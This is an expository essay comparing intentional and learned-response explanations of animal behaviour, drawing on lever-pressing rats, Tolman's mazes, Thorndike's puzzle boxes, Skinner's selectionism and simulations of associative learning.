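# Intention and learned response as explanations of behaviour in living things and machines

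## The question: one behaviour, two explanations

A rat that presses a lever for sugar solution is a stock example in psychology and the philosophy of action, because there are two different ways to explain what it does. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) describes a very simple version. Each time the rat presses the lever, sugar solution drips into a bowl, and after several presses the rat can go over and drink. The rat presses only occasionally at first, but much more often once it has found the sugar.

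One explanation of why the rat presses the lever is that it wants sugar solution and believes that pressing will produce some. This is an intentional explanation, meaning one that accounts for behaviour by showing that it made sense given the agent's goals, desires, beliefs or intentions.

The other answer leaves out the rat's wants and beliefs. In the past the rat saw the lever, pressed it, and got sugar. Each time, the sugar strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, until the sight alone could trigger the movement. The rat need not have sugar in mind when it presses. Psychologists call such a link a stimulus-response (S-R) association. A learned-response explanation accounts for behaviour by responses that past experience has attached to stimuli, without reference to a goal.

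Both explanations involve the sugar, but at different times. In the S-R account, only the sugar that followed earlier presses matters. As Blaisdell (2008) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, the outcome in this account strengthens the link between stimulus and response but is not part of what the animal learns. Blaisdell suggests that a strict behaviourist, asked why the chicken crossed the road, would say that it had crossed before and that something satisfying had followed each time. In the intentional account, the rat presses because it expects sugar to follow.

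The word "association" can mislead here. In Butterfill's own version of the response explanation, the rat associates pressing with sugar and presses because it prefers sugar, which is already much closer to wanting and believing. Learning theorists call a learned link between an action and its outcome a response-outcome association, or R-O association. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021), a rat with such a link presses when it values the outcome. People on both sides can accept the R-O association and still disagree about whether the rat has a belief and a desire or only something that does a similar job, so the S-R account gives the sharper contrast.

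### Behaviour, action and agency

Behaviour is anything that a living thing or a machine observably does, including sneezing and blinking. Action is the narrower category of what an agent does, as opposed to what merely happens to it. To bring out the difference, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if you take away the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes up his question.

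The usual answer in recent philosophy, from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that intention is what remains. In one version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, you meant to turn on the light and did not mean to alert anyone, but alerting the burglar is still something you did. If the rat acts, its pressing could likewise be intentional as "getting sugar" and unintentional as "adding a point to the experimenter's graph".

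Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely be moved. Views differ widely on what it requires. In the loosest sense, anything that affects anything else has agency, as when acid "acts on" metal. In the standard sense, an agent needs desires, beliefs and intentions that cause its movements in the right way. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a much less demanding definition, which includes bacteria: a minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal.

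So on the more demanding view, whether the rat's pressing is an action may depend on which explanation is correct. "Behaviour" is the safer word because it leaves that question open.

### Intention and "intentionality"

An intention is a state of being set on doing something or bringing something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes three forms: an intention for the future (to finish an article by the end of the month), an intention with which someone acts (typing in order to write the opening sentence), and doing something intentionally. A rat that presses in order to get sugar would be acting intentionally, and with a further intention, even if it had no intentions for the future.

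Intention also involves commitment, which even a person's strongest desire does not. Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a suitable desire together with a suitable belief. He later gave this up because a person can intend to do something without having taken any step towards it. For example, a reviewer can intend to write a review before opening the book. Most philosophers of action now agree that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs.

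The argument about animals still mostly uses the simpler pair, desire and belief. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate a condition they had proposed five years earlier. An animal's action warrants an intentional explanation only if experimental evidence shows that it comes from the rational interaction of a desire with an instrumental belief, which is a belief that the action brings about a particular result. For the rat, the desire is for sugar, and the belief is that pressing produces it.

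Philosophers use "intentionality" as a technical term for the power of mental states to be about something or to represent it. Intentions have this power, but so do beliefs, hopes, loves and hatreds. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets. A rat's fear of a cat, if it is a fear in the full sense, is about the cat, but the rat can be afraid without yet intending to do anything. Intention and intentionality are connected in the lever-pressing case, because a rat can hardly want sugar, or believe anything about levers, unless it has some state that is about sugar or levers. But evidence that an animal represents its surroundings is not yet evidence that it presses the lever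 in order to get something.

### Stimulus, response and reinforcement

The vocabulary of the learned-response explanation comes from the laboratory. A stimulus is something in the animal's situation that it can detect and that can come to set off behaviour. The stimulus was very easy to identify in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017). Rats waited for a lever to enter the chamber, which they could both see and hear, and then had to press it five times for a reward of sucrose solution or grain pellets. In many other experiments the lever is there all along, and the stimulus is less obvious. It can be the chamber as a whole, as Bouton reports that habitual pressing weakens when researchers test the rat in a different chamber.

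A response is the behaviour that a stimulus sets off, in this case the press. Reinforcement is the strengthening of a response by what follows it, and the sugar is the reinforcer. Someone who favours the intentional explanation can agree that sugar reinforced the pressing, meaning that the rat presses more because sugar followed, but the two explanations differ on what the rat learned from it.

Conditioning, the learning that experiments of this type produce, comes in two forms that can look the same from outside. In instrumental conditioning, the animal learns a response through what the response brings about, as when sugar comes only after a press. In classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning, a stimulus comes to evoke a response because it regularly precedes something that matters to the animal, whatever the animal does. A pigeon that has often seen a small visual signal just before food arrives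 will start to peck at the signal, and it looks just as if the bird were pecking to get the food.

Heyes and Dickinson show what happened to one such pigeon when each peck at the signal cancelled the food. At first the bird pecked on every trial, so no food came. The signal therefore stopped predicting food, and in time the pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through two full cycles of this in forty trials. The pecking returned because food had come when the bird didn't peck, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it pecks because it believes pecking brings food. Blaisdell cites a similar result from a 1979 experiment by Peter Holland, in which rats came to approach a food tray during a tone, although the food did not come if they approached.

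Anyone asking whether the rat presses the lever from desire or from an S-R association first needs some evidence that the pressing is instrumental.

### Four ways the explanations could be related

Suppose that it is. There are then at least four ways in which the two explanations could stand to each other.

The two explanations could be rivals. The rat would then press the lever either because it wants sugar or because the lever triggers the press, but not both. The dispute began roughly this way. Around 1900, Edward Thorndike timed cats as they learned to escape from boxes, and concluded that a cat did not understand how its actions were related to its release. In the 1930s, Edward Tolman argued that expectations of an outcome drive what animals do.

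On a partition view, each explanation is true of different behaviours. In its early sessions, a rat might press a lever because it wants sugar, and after long practice it might press out of habit. Bouton divides instrumental behaviour in general into goal-directed actions and habits, and human behaviour is thought to divide in the same way. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* contrasts the habit of looking both ways before crossing a street, which ideally continues even when there is no traffic, with the goal-directed action of working out a journey to somewhere new.

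Under compatibility, both explanations are true of the same behaviour. The rat presses because it wants sugar, and also because of a link that past reward has built. Driving is perhaps the easiest human example. Many of the driver's movements are automatic, and some philosophers explain them without any mental representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, defenders of the standard theory reply that automatic routines usually serve the driver's goals, so a full explanation has to mention those goals too.

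The last possibility is complementarity in the physicist Niels Bohr's strict sense, in which two descriptions are both needed but apply only under mutually exclusive conditions. A full account of the rat would need both its wants and its learned responses, but the conditions for explaining its pressing in one way would rule out the other explanation at the same time. Bohr's claim is much stronger than the everyday sense of "complementary", which is usually little more than "compatible and useful together".

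Partition keeps much of the original dispute, because each press still has only one correct explanation, though some presses have one type and some the other. Compatibility drops that exclusiveness. Complementarity keeps a different kind of exclusion, since neither explanation is false and the problem lies in using them together. Experiments can therefore test some of these four positions better than others. If some presses turned out to depend on the rat's present desire for sugar and others did not, that would count against the claim that a single explanation covers all behaviour. It would do much less to settle whether a press that depends on the desire also has a true learned-response explanation.

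### Why the choice matters

The explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose illness has put the rat off sugar. If it was pressing the lever because it wanted sugar, it should now press less; if the sight of the lever was triggering the press, it should carry on much as before, at least until new experience weakens the link. Psychologists use this as a standard test, called outcome devaluation. The explanations also differ over what should happen when the lever jams. On the usual philosophical account of purposive behaviour, which Butterfill cites, a goal can lead to any of a range of actions, normally whichever best achieves it. So a rat that wants sugar and knows another way to get it has a reason to do that instead, whereas an S-R association links the lever only to pressing.

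Predicting behaviour from wants and beliefs is complicated because neither can explain behaviour without the other, as Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior*. An observer can therefore tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only by already knowing what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat that presses a lever may want sugar and believe that pressing delivers it, or it may just like the click. An observer with enough freedom to adjust the belief to suit the desire could fit an intentional explanation to nearly anything the rat did.

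The choice between the two explanations matters for people partly because, unlike rats, they can be blamed for what they do. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, moral judgement is mainly about intentional actions, although people sometimes deserve blame for what they did not intend, like the drunk driver who injures someone by accident. In the case of addiction, some researchers think habit plays an important part in drug dependence, which Bouton notes would help explain why addictions seem to be out of voluntary control. Others doubt that habit is so important. Someone who takes a drug because they want its effects may make the same movements as someone whose surroundings set off a practised routine, but it is not obvious that the two deserve the same judgement or would benefit from the same help.

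People readily see minds at work. In a 1944 study, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers described even animated shapes in terms of desires and intentions. Heyes and Dickinson remark that sunflowers turning towards light and mimosas reacting to touch also invite intentional explanations. They conclude that no realist view of animal minds will be credible until somebody can specify when such explanations are *not* acceptable. That seems right, at least for anyone who thinks a desire is a real state of the animal and not just a handy way of talking about it.

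According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system wherever doing so supports successful predictions, which leaves no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to a robot. Realists also require the system to have internal states with the right content, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues required a minimal agent to maintain itself through metabolism, so they counted the bacterium as an agent but excluded the robot.

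## The case for explaining behaviour by intention

If someone blocks a hungry rat's usual route to food, the rat will often find another. Defenders of intentional explanation consider this their best evidence, because a single desire for food can explain movements that otherwise have little in common.

### Doing what the goal requires

Charles Taylor made this idea precise in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), as part of an attack on behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain what animals and people do by laws linking stimuli to responses. According to his definition, quoted by Ayers (1984) in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, a piece of behaviour B happens for the sake of a goal G if it happens because G required B in the situation S just before it.

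Suppose a rat is in a T-shaped maze with food at the left end. Getting the food requires a left turn, so the rat goes left. If the experimenter moves the food to the right end and the rat finds out, getting it requires a right turn, so the rat goes right. Taylor can explain both turns by saying that the rat does what getting food requires, whereas a stimulus-response theorist needs a separate link for each turn.

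Often more than one action would achieve the goal. Ayers imagines reaching into a basket that holds an apple, an orange and a banana. Wanting something to eat only partly explains taking the banana, because the apple would have served as well. If you had agreed to eat no more apples or oranges, your purpose would explain the choice much more fully. Taylor adds that B must be what G requires *in the view of the agent*. A rat that hasn't found out about the move will still go left, and does so just as purposively as when left was correct.

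Taylor insisted that such explanations can be tested, because an experimenter can change what the goal requires and watch what the animal does. He also thought that his analysis made purpose incompatible with a certain kind of causal explanation. Sher (1975) replies in *Charles Taylor on purpose and causation* that even if the analysis were correct, all actions could still have causes.

Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, turns Taylor's idea into a rule. An animal is A/G if its situation and makeup are such that doing A now would soon get it G. It has G as its goal if, for any A it can do, it does A whenever it *registers* that it is A/G. Registering is Bennett's broad term for having the information, and he treats belief as a more demanding kind of registering. Without the registering condition, no animal would satisfy the rule. For example, Bennett could decide to hand over G only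 if the animal lies down and stands up three times in quick succession, and the animal would not do this unless it knew about his decision.

The analysis may be too broad. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, gives a simplified version that he attributes to both Taylor and Larry Wright: B occurs for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because it does. Ice in a rock crevice fits this definition rather well. The ice keeps the crevice open and is there because it does so, but nobody thinks it is there for that purpose. Andrew Woodfield excluded such cases by requiring that the result be good for the thing in question, and ice has no welfare. Taylor's own clause about the agent's view would also exclude the ice, but the analysis then depends heavily on that clause, and an observer needs some way to find out what an animal's view is.

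Ruth Millikan has a different objection. She doubts that a present tendency can cause anything, and thinks the second condition should be that B occurs because *past* instances of B brought about G. An S-R theorist could likewise say that the rat presses the lever now because past presses brought sugar. Koons replies that "pressing tends to bring sugar" is a general fact, not an event at some moment, and that general facts can help to explain what happens now. That may be right, but this fact can presumably affect the rat only through its past experience. Any difference between Taylor and the S-R theorist should therefore appear when circumstances change and past experience indicates that a new movement is needed.

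The ordinary lever experiment does not reveal this well, because its equipment counts presses automatically and, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, ignores how the animal reaches the lever and whether it uses a different paw each time. The presses have their result in common, which seems to support Taylor. But B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, also claimed that purpose was the subject of his work on operant, or instrumental, behaviour. *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism* (1976) argues that Taylor's analysis gives this claim limited support, and that Taylor was wrong to treat all behaviourist research as mechanistic. A change of paw is therefore weak evidence for either side.

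### Can a belief and a desire explain anything at all?

Because beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination, critics have long suspected that intentional explanation is too easy. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, describes a "libertine procedure" for abusing it, which is to invent, for each piece of behaviour, a belief and a desire that would have produced it. One could say that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or because it wanted food and thought the treetop was edible. Both explanations fit, so there is no reason to pick either. The procedure also predicts nothing, because it puts no limits on what the animal will want or think next.

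Bennett answers that a serious observer has to explain many episodes at once, and that what they say about one limits what they can say about the others. An animal's beliefs have to depend in some regular way on what its senses take in. Its basic desires have to stay the same or change slowly, unless something observable changes them, as when a hungry animal gorges itself.

Bennett's example of an animal that screams at an eagle illustrates these constraints. If the animal screams because it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will kill it, the animal should show some interest in eating eagles on other days, and it should stop believing that screams kill eagles after a few have flown off unharmed. A theorist could invent further beliefs to explain why neither happens, but each would have to fit all the other episodes as well. Even so, Bennett accepts Daniel Dennett's argument that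 there may sometimes be no fact about which of two slightly different accounts is correct.

An intentional explanation can meet these constraints and still be worse than a simpler one. Suppose an animal gives a certain call whenever a black patch fills at least one per cent of a clear sky. The animal may think there is a predator and want to warn its group, or the patch may just trigger the call. Bennett's test is to vary the circumstances. If the animal also calls at dozens of other sights, sounds and smells, a stimulus-response explanation needs dozens of separate links. If these stimuli have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator, the best single explanation is that the animal thinks a predator is near. But if a faint smell is present every time, the stimulus-response explanation is better, because it needs only one link.

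Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, argues that an intentional explanation is legitimate only if it unites a set of episodes that no single mechanical explanation covers. His example is a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. We might say that it wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it. If we then learned that one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement, most of us would lose interest in the chameleon's thoughts.

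Christopher Peacocke objected that this makes intentional explanation spurious for any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that the answer depends on how the creature detects them. He sees no strong reason to credit it with thoughts if one movement always follows one kind of stimulus, but if it makes the movement in response to many different clues, it meets the condition. This seems reasonable, although it makes having a mind a matter of degree, as Bennett admits.

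Explanations by intention would still be useful even if we had a complete physiology. Bennett imagines a physiologist who can predict an animal's movements almost perfectly as a predator approaches, but who may be unable to tell whether the animal will reach a tree or fall just short of it. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can't predict whether it will climb, swim or lie still, but can predict that it will do something likely to save it. This second prediction relies on a different pattern, which someone with a perfect description of the animal's nerves and muscles could miss.

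By this standard, a rat that presses one lever in one chamber is poor evidence of wants and beliefs, however often it presses.

### Tolman's mazes

Edward Tolman used mazes, which make it much easier to separate what an animal has learned from the movements it has practised. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik published an experiment on what was later called latent learning. Hungry rats ran once a day for seventeen days through a maze with fourteen choice points, and each entry into a blind alley counted as an error. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell steadily from about ten a run to two or three. A second group never found food in the maze and improved much less, still making around six errors a run by the end of the experiment.

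The third group found no food for ten days and did about as badly as the second. On day 11, the third group found food at the end. On day 12, they made about as few errors as the rats that had found food every day, and they continued to do at least as well.

This was hard to explain with the standard S-R theory. By day 12 the first group had received eleven rewards for getting through the maze and the third group had received one. If each reward slightly strengthens the correct turns, one should not have been enough for the third group to catch up. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the maze all along and had no reason to show it until there was food. In intentional terms, these rats already had most of the relevant beliefs, and on day 11 they learned that the maze led to something they wanted.

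A reward theorist could point out that even the second group improved somewhat, perhaps because getting out of the maze was a small reward. That would explain slow learning without food, but not, by itself, why performance jumped after a single meal.

In later experiments on place learning, Tolman tested whether rats learn a movement or a location. In 1946 he, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish put rats on a cross-shaped maze and started them sometimes from one end and sometimes from the other. For eight rats the food was always in the same place, so they had to turn right from one start and left from the other. Another eight always had to turn the same way, which took them to different places. All eight rats in the first group learned the task within eight trials. None of the second group learned as fast, and five still hadn't succeeded after seventy-two trials.

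If a response is a movement of the body, the second task should have been easier, because it needed only one movement. The place learners did what Taylor's definition describes, turning whichever way led to the food. But in 1957 Frank Restle reviewed the many experiments that followed and concluded that rats use whatever cues are available, so places are easier to learn when there is plenty to see around the maze. An S-R theorist can also say that the rats learned to approach a landmark, such as a lamp or a window, which is still a response to a stimulus even if it takes a left turn one day and a right turn the next.

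### Hull's reply

Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist of the period, wanted to explain expectation itself as a learned response, and in the early 1930s he proposed a mechanism for this.

A rat that eats in the goal box salivates, licks and chews. Small parts of this behaviour can occur without food, and they become attached to the sights and smells of the box. They then start to occur earlier, in parts of the maze that resemble the box or lead up to it. Hull called these partial responses fractional anticipatory goal responses. Each one also produces a sensation, which is a stimulus like any other and can help to trigger running or turning. So when Tolman says that the rat expects food, Hull can say that the rat is already making small eating responses, and that the sensations from them keep it moving towards the food.

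This ingenious reply lets an S-R theorist explain why a single meal might matter so much. The rats could have formed weak links during the first ten days, perhaps from the small reward of getting out of the maze. The food on day 11 added anticipatory responses, which made the rats act on links they already had. Hull's later theory, and Kenneth Spence's development of it, therefore separated the strength of a habit from the incentive to perform it.

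The rats on day 12 ran harder, but they also chose correctly at most of the fourteen choice points. Anticipatory eating could guide these choices only if the correct alleys triggered it more strongly than the blind ones. The rats had eaten only once in the goal box, so the obvious explanation for such a difference is that they had already linked each part of the correct route to the next, and so to the box, before there was any food there. This is very close to what Tolman said they had learned.

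Later researchers also found that salivation in animals working for food often failed to come before the action it was supposed to drive. Some of Hull's successors instead treated the anticipatory response as something in the brain, but an unobserved inner state that anticipates food and guides the animal towards it is hard to distinguish from an expectation.

Edwin Guthrie, another S-R theorist, complained in 1935 that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought", since knowing the way to the food doesn't make a rat go there. This is a fair criticism of any theory that contains only knowledge. An intentional explanation also includes desire, so the rat does what it thinks will get it what it wants.

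Tolman's experiments are strong evidence against the theory that animals learn only rewarded movements. They are weaker evidence that a rat has beliefs and desires like a person's, since a rat could use what it has learned about a maze without considering why it should turn left.

### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill thinks philosophers have confused two kinds of intentional explanation, only one of which requires an agent to consider its reasons. He starts with a man named Ashwin, who buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. Sarah might like lilies, or she might have no special liking for them but appreciate being given flowers. Either fact would justify the purchase, so Butterfill asks what makes one of them Ashwin's actual reason.

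Butterfill calls one answer Mentalist and finds it in David Velleman and in Donald Davidson, who also held that reasons are causes. The Mentalist says that Ashwin's state of mind determines what his reason is. If he acts on the thought that Sarah likes lilies, then that is his reason.

The Teleologist says the function of an action determines the agent's reason for it. On Millikan's version, Ashwin buys lilies now because similar purchases have cheered people up in the past. If they worked because the recipients liked lilies, then Sarah's liking lilies is his reason. On Rowland Stout's version, which leaves out the history, the reason depends on what has to be true for this type of action to be suited to its purpose.

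A Teleologist and a Mentalist could agree about Ashwin's reason in every case and still disagree about whether his belief or the conditions for his action's success come first. The Teleologist can work out what has to be true for the action to succeed in the normal way, and then define Ashwin's belief as the belief that this is true. The Mentalist can start with the belief and work out the conditions for success from it.

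Butterfill uses another example to show that acting on a belief is not enough for the Mentalist. Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him, and he favours her because he believes she is rich. But he also believes that rich people are unmoved by favouritism, so he doesn't regard her wealth as a reason to favour her, even though his belief about it drives him to do so. Butterfill argues that the Mentalist must therefore require agents to see their reasons *as* reasons, which rules out rats and much human behaviour. For example, someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without any view about whether they could catch it or whether the driver might notice and wait.

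Butterfill concludes that each side is right about a different kind of action. Running for the bus is purposive, and there are reasons for it, but the runner need not be aware of them. He puts the rat's lever-pressing in the same category, based on experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Other actions happen partly because the agent finds them reasonable, and those need the Mentalist's explanation.

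To show that the Teleologist can't explain everything, Butterfill describes Tom, who is driving Ayesha and wants to impress her. Tom overtakes recklessly. He isn't in a blind frenzy, so the overtaking has a purpose, but it is irrational because he knows that bad driving won't impress her. For the Teleologist, Tom's reasons are the conditions under which his action would normally succeed, and these always count in favour of the action. They therefore can't include the fact that Ayesha will be unimpressed, which is what makes the overtaking irrational.

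The Teleologist may be able to explain more of Tom's behaviour than Butterfill allows. A Teleologist could say that showing off has often impressed people, that Tom's overtaking has the same function, and that the normal conditions for its success are missing this time. The overtaking would then be purposive but unsuccessful. This account would still leave out the fact that Tom is acting against his own judgement, which makes his case different from an honest mistake. So some human actions do seem to need the Mentalist's explanation.

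Given this distinction, showing that a rat can't think about its reasons doesn't show that it has no purpose. But the Teleologist's explanation, at least in Millikan's version, again relies on what worked in the past. Butterfill notes that Millikan sees no sharp line between purposive behaviour and behaviour that merely has a biological function.

### Agents without beliefs

Davidson held that belief and intention require language, so a rat could have neither. Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, accepts that he may be right about belief but denies that this stops animals from being agents. She agrees with him that the argument is about a notion of agency people already share, not about which definition to adopt. She thinks that notion is more basic than that of belief.

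Part of her evidence comes from infants. Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues showed seven-month-olds a film in which one object moved towards another but stopped short of it, and the second then began to move. The infants looked longer at this film than at one in which the objects touched, which suggests that it surprised them. When people took the place of the objects, the difference disappeared. Infants of this age therefore seem to expect that people can start moving without a push.

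György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation of a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the obstacle was removed, the infants looked longer if the small circle made the familiar jump than if it went straight across, which they had not seen before. They apparently expected it to take the efficient route to its goal. Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra argue that infants can form this expectation from the action, the goal and the obstacles alone, without attributing any beliefs. According to the psychologist Alan Leslie, infants begin to understand goals at six to eight months, but states such as belief and pretence only in their second year.

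The infants in these experiments were watching shapes on a screen, which had no goals, so the results are evidence about what the concept of an agent involves, not about which things are agents. They support Steward's claim that someone can think of a creature as pursuing a goal without thinking of it as having beliefs. Steward argues that this is also true of the adult concept, whatever the truth about infants. If she is right, someone who doubts that a rat has beliefs can still say that it turned left in order to get food.

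## The case for explaining behaviour by learned response

A behaviourist would object to saying that a rat turns left in order to get food. On this view, the rat turns left because doing so has brought food before, and anyone who cites a purpose has mistaken something in the rat's past for something in its future. Behaviourists accept that what animals do usually suits their needs, but they want to explain why without assuming from the start that the animal is clever enough to work out what to do.

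### Thorndike's cats

Most claims about clever animals came from anecdotes, and Edward Thorndike (1911) points out in *Animal Intelligence* that people pass on only the flattering ones. Dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody mentions it, but if one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads. So Thorndike ran experiments, which he first published in June 1898, according to Clark (2019).

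Thorndike put hungry cats in wooden boxes about twenty inches long and twelve inches high, with food outside where they could see it. A cat could open the door by a simple act such as pulling a loop of cord, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. Thorndike timed each escape and then put the cat back in the box. At first nearly all the cats paid little attention to the food. They tried to squeeze through the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at whatever they could reach until a paw caught the loop.

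One cat took 160 seconds to get out of its box the first time. Its next four escapes took 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and by the end of 24 trials it escaped in six or seven seconds. If the cat had understood the loop after its first success, it should have used it promptly from then on. Thorndike concluded that the pleasure of success gradually "stamped in" the movement that worked, while the useless movements died out. With two of the boxes, though, some cats came close to learning from a single success. Thorndike attributed this to their attention to the movement.

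In one box, Thorndike opened the door himself whenever the cat licked itself. Other cats had to scratch themselves to get out. Both groups learned what to do, although nothing about licking or scratching would lead a cat, or a person, to expect a door to open. After a while the lick shrank to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue, and Thorndike admitted he didn't know why. The cats' learning is good evidence that a cat can learn what works without any insight into how it works. It is weaker evidence that the cats didn't expect to be released, since they may have learned that release follows licking or scratching.

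Thorndike summarised his results in the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. He defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve, so an observer can identify it without knowing how the animal feels. Timing also matters. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button that opened the door after one second, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

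Thorndike also rejected the popular idea that needing a certain behaviour helps to produce it. A trapped cat claws because cats inherit a tendency to claw when trapped, and the relief of getting out strengthens whichever movement happened to come before it. So for Thorndike, nothing an animal does has a purpose in Taylor's sense of happening because a goal requires it.

### Skinner on purpose

The law of effect works rather like natural selection, in that movements vary and the successful ones are repeated. B. F. Skinner based his account of purpose on this comparison. His *Selection by Consequences* (1981) argues that the same type of cause operates on species, on the behaviour of individuals and on cultures. A species has eyes because some earlier members happened to see better and were more likely to pass on the variation, not so that its members can see better.

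Skinner writes that the consequences of learned behaviour are "not what the behavior is now for". They only resemble the earlier consequences that shaped it. The drops of sugar a rat has already received can explain why it presses a lever, but the next drop can't, because it doesn't exist yet.

The obvious reply is that the rat's present desire for sugar, together with what it remembers about the lever, causes its behaviour, not the future sugar. Skinner thinks this reply invents a present cause to stand in for a past one. In his view, people's experiences change them so that they later behave differently, but people don't store copies of those experiences to look up when they need to act. He is surely right that a change need not be a record, as when exercise strengthens a muscle. But some changes seem to be records, and Skinner gives no argument that learning never produces one.

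In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) rejects the common belief that behaviourism has no place for intention or purpose. He holds that talk about purpose is disguised talk about past consequences, so "she went to the cupboard to get a biscuit" is an acceptable, if loose, way to describe someone who has found biscuits in cupboards before.

Morris notes that Skinner and his followers didn't regard their work as stimulus-response psychology, although the list also includes the belief that behaviourism treats behaviour simply as a set of responses to stimuli. They thought that most of the behaviour that reinforcement selects has little or no connection with any triggering stimulus at first. The surroundings come to control it only later, because it is reinforced in some places and not in others.

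Skinner's selection also has the advantage over Darwin's that people can watch it happen. Biologists mostly have to reconstruct how a complicated organ evolved, whereas an experimenter can build up complicated behaviour in the laboratory. The experimenter rewards a rough version of the behaviour and then only closer and closer versions, a method Skinner called shaping.

### A rule for learning from error

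"Stamping in" is vague about how much each reward contributes. Later theorists made it precise with a rule that corrects errors:

V becomes V + a(R − V)

V is the stored value of a certain response in a certain situation, R is the size of the reward that follows, and *a* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The error, R − V, is how far the reward exceeded or fell short of the stored value.

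Suppose V starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.2 and each reward is worth 1. After the first reward, V is 0 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. The second reward adds 0.2 × 0.80, which brings V to 0.36, and the third brings it to 0.49. After ten rewards it is about 0.89. Each reward closes a fifth of the remaining gap between V and 1, so each raises V by less than the one before. If the rewards then stop, R is 0 and the same rule lowers V to 0.71 after one unrewarded response and 0.57 after two.

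Thorndike's bond carries no value of this kind. Its strength is just the likelihood that a nerve current will pass from the situation to that response and not to some other. For example, Thorndike thought that repetition strengthens a bond by itself, so that even a response with an indifferent result could win a stronger bond than a more satisfying one that the animal rarely made. Under the error-correcting rule, repetition without reward adds nothing. If V starts at 0 and R is always 0, V stays at 0 however many times the animal repeats the response. (Whether some habits in the brain form without values is a question for experiments.)

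V is still very different from a desire for sugar. It records only how good the results have been, not what they were, so sugar and water could produce the same number. An animal guided by V alone would keep pressing after it had stopped liking sugar, just like a rat with only an S-R association.

### Planning without a plan

Under the rule described so far, a response gains value only if a reward comes straight after it, which would leave a great deal of animal behaviour unexplained. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) tested how much more an extended version of the rule can explain. He used it to simulate two well-known experiments that the original researchers had interpreted as evidence of planning.

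In the earlier experiment, which Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call published in 2006, orangutans and bonobos learned to get a reward from an apparatus with a tube or a hook. The researchers then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape then went to a waiting room. If it had chosen the useful tool, it could return to use it an hour later, or fourteen hours later in one test.

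Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran a similar experiment with ravens in 2017. The birds learned to get food by putting a stone in a device or handing a bottle cap to a person. In most tests they had to wait fifteen minutes or seventeen hours before they could use the object they had chosen. In some tests they could have taken a less attractive piece of food immediately.

Lind's model stores two types of value. One, like V above, is the value of making a response to a stimulus. The other is the value of the stimulus itself, which rises when the stimulus leads to something good. A stimulus that has gained value can then reward whatever the animal did to reach it. Learning theorists call this conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers rely on it when they use a clicker. If a rabbit has often heard a click just before food, it will learn to do things that produce only the click.

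Value spreads backwards along a chain of steps. An ape sees the tube, takes it, comes to the apparatus, uses the tube and gets food. Suppose that every value starts at 0, with the same learning rate and reward as before. On the first run, the food raises the value of the apparatus to 0.20, but the value of taking the tube stays at 0 because the apparatus was still worth 0 when the ape reached it. On the second run, taking the tube leads to an apparatus worth 0.20, so its value rises by a fifth of that, to 0.04. It reaches about 0.10 after the third run and about 0.62 after the tenth, so the tube is then worth taking even with no food in sight.

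Lind's own simulations used a larger reward, a small penalty for each action, and a rule that made the more valuable choice more likely but not certain. The long delays mattered little because the animals had already learned the values in training, and Lind treats these values as long-term memories that don't fade overnight.

He ran 500 simulated animals through each experiment. They chose the useful objects more often than chance, as the real animals did, and they also reproduced several of the finer patterns:

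- The ravens did better overall than the apes. Lind suggests that this was because they had more training and had also learned beforehand that the other objects were useless.
- The apes improved during the tests with the tube and got worse when the hook replaced it.
- The ravens preferred a stone or a bottle cap to the small piece of food. In the model, these objects had become worth more than the food.
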